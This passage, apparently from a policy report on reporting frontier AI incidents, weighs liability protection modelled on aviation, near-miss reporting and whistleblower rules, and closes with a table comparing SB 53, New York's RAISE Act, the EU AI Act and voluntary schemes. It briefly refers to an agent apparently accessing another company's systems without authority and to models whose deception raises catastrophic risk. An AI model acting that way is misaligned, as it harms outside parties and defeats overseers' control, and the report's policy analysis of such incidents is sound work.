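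The argument against liability protection is that somebody has to pay for the harm. Hugging Face had to deal with an attack it did nothing to cause, and it would be unfair if OpenAI could avoid a claim by filing a report. Protection also gives developers little reason to be frank if they face little liability to begin with. Fischer and Presta note that the main US anti-hacking law requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authority, which is hard to apply to an agent acting by itself.

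Aviation's protection covers individuals' honest mistakes but not accidents, and airlines remain liable to passengers, so it is much narrower than blanket immunity for companies. In American lawsuits for damages, parties also cannot use the NTSB's accident reports as evidence, though they can generally use the facts its investigators collect. Under a similar rule for frontier AI, Hugging Face could sue using its own logs and OpenAI's records as evidence, but not the independent investigator's conclusions about the cause.

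The strongest case for protection is therefore the near miss, because protecting the developer deprives nobody of a legal claim. A developer that promptly reported a near miss could avoid a fine, while one whose incident harmed outsiders would have to report it and face ordinary liability. NASA's ten-day limit can run from when the pilot should have known of the violation. With the same wording, a developer that failed to check its logs for two months could lose its protection, which would give it a reason to check them sooner.

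Employees who report safety problems also need protection, because they may be the only people outside management who know about them. SB 53 bars retaliation against certain employees who report catastrophic dangers or violations of the law. But Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The final version covers employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed an agent misbehaving might have to rely on more general laws for protection. Aviation's system, by contrast, does not restrict reporting to safety staff.

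### The regimes side by side

| Regime | Near misses | Internal use | Protected reporting | Independent investigation | Shared lessons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Only deception that materially raises catastrophic risk | Incidents that meet the threshold, plus regular summaries of risk assessments | Some safety staff | Not required | Yearly anonymised summary from 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 2027) | Same as California | Incidents that meet the threshold | General state whistleblower law | Not required | Yearly report from a state office |
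| EU AI Act | No clear duty | Unclear for unreleased models | EU whistleblower law | Not required, but the AI Office can investigate | No routine duty |
| Federal practices (voluntary) | Yes | Yes | No legal immunity | Encourages work with outside auditors | Encourages public sharing |
| OpenAI's framework (voluntary) | Yes, if OpenAI chooses | Yes | Employees can appeal to senior leaders | By invitation | Published case reports |
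| SAFE (proposed) | If members share them | If members share them | Confidential, with no legal immunity | No power to require one | Mainly among members |
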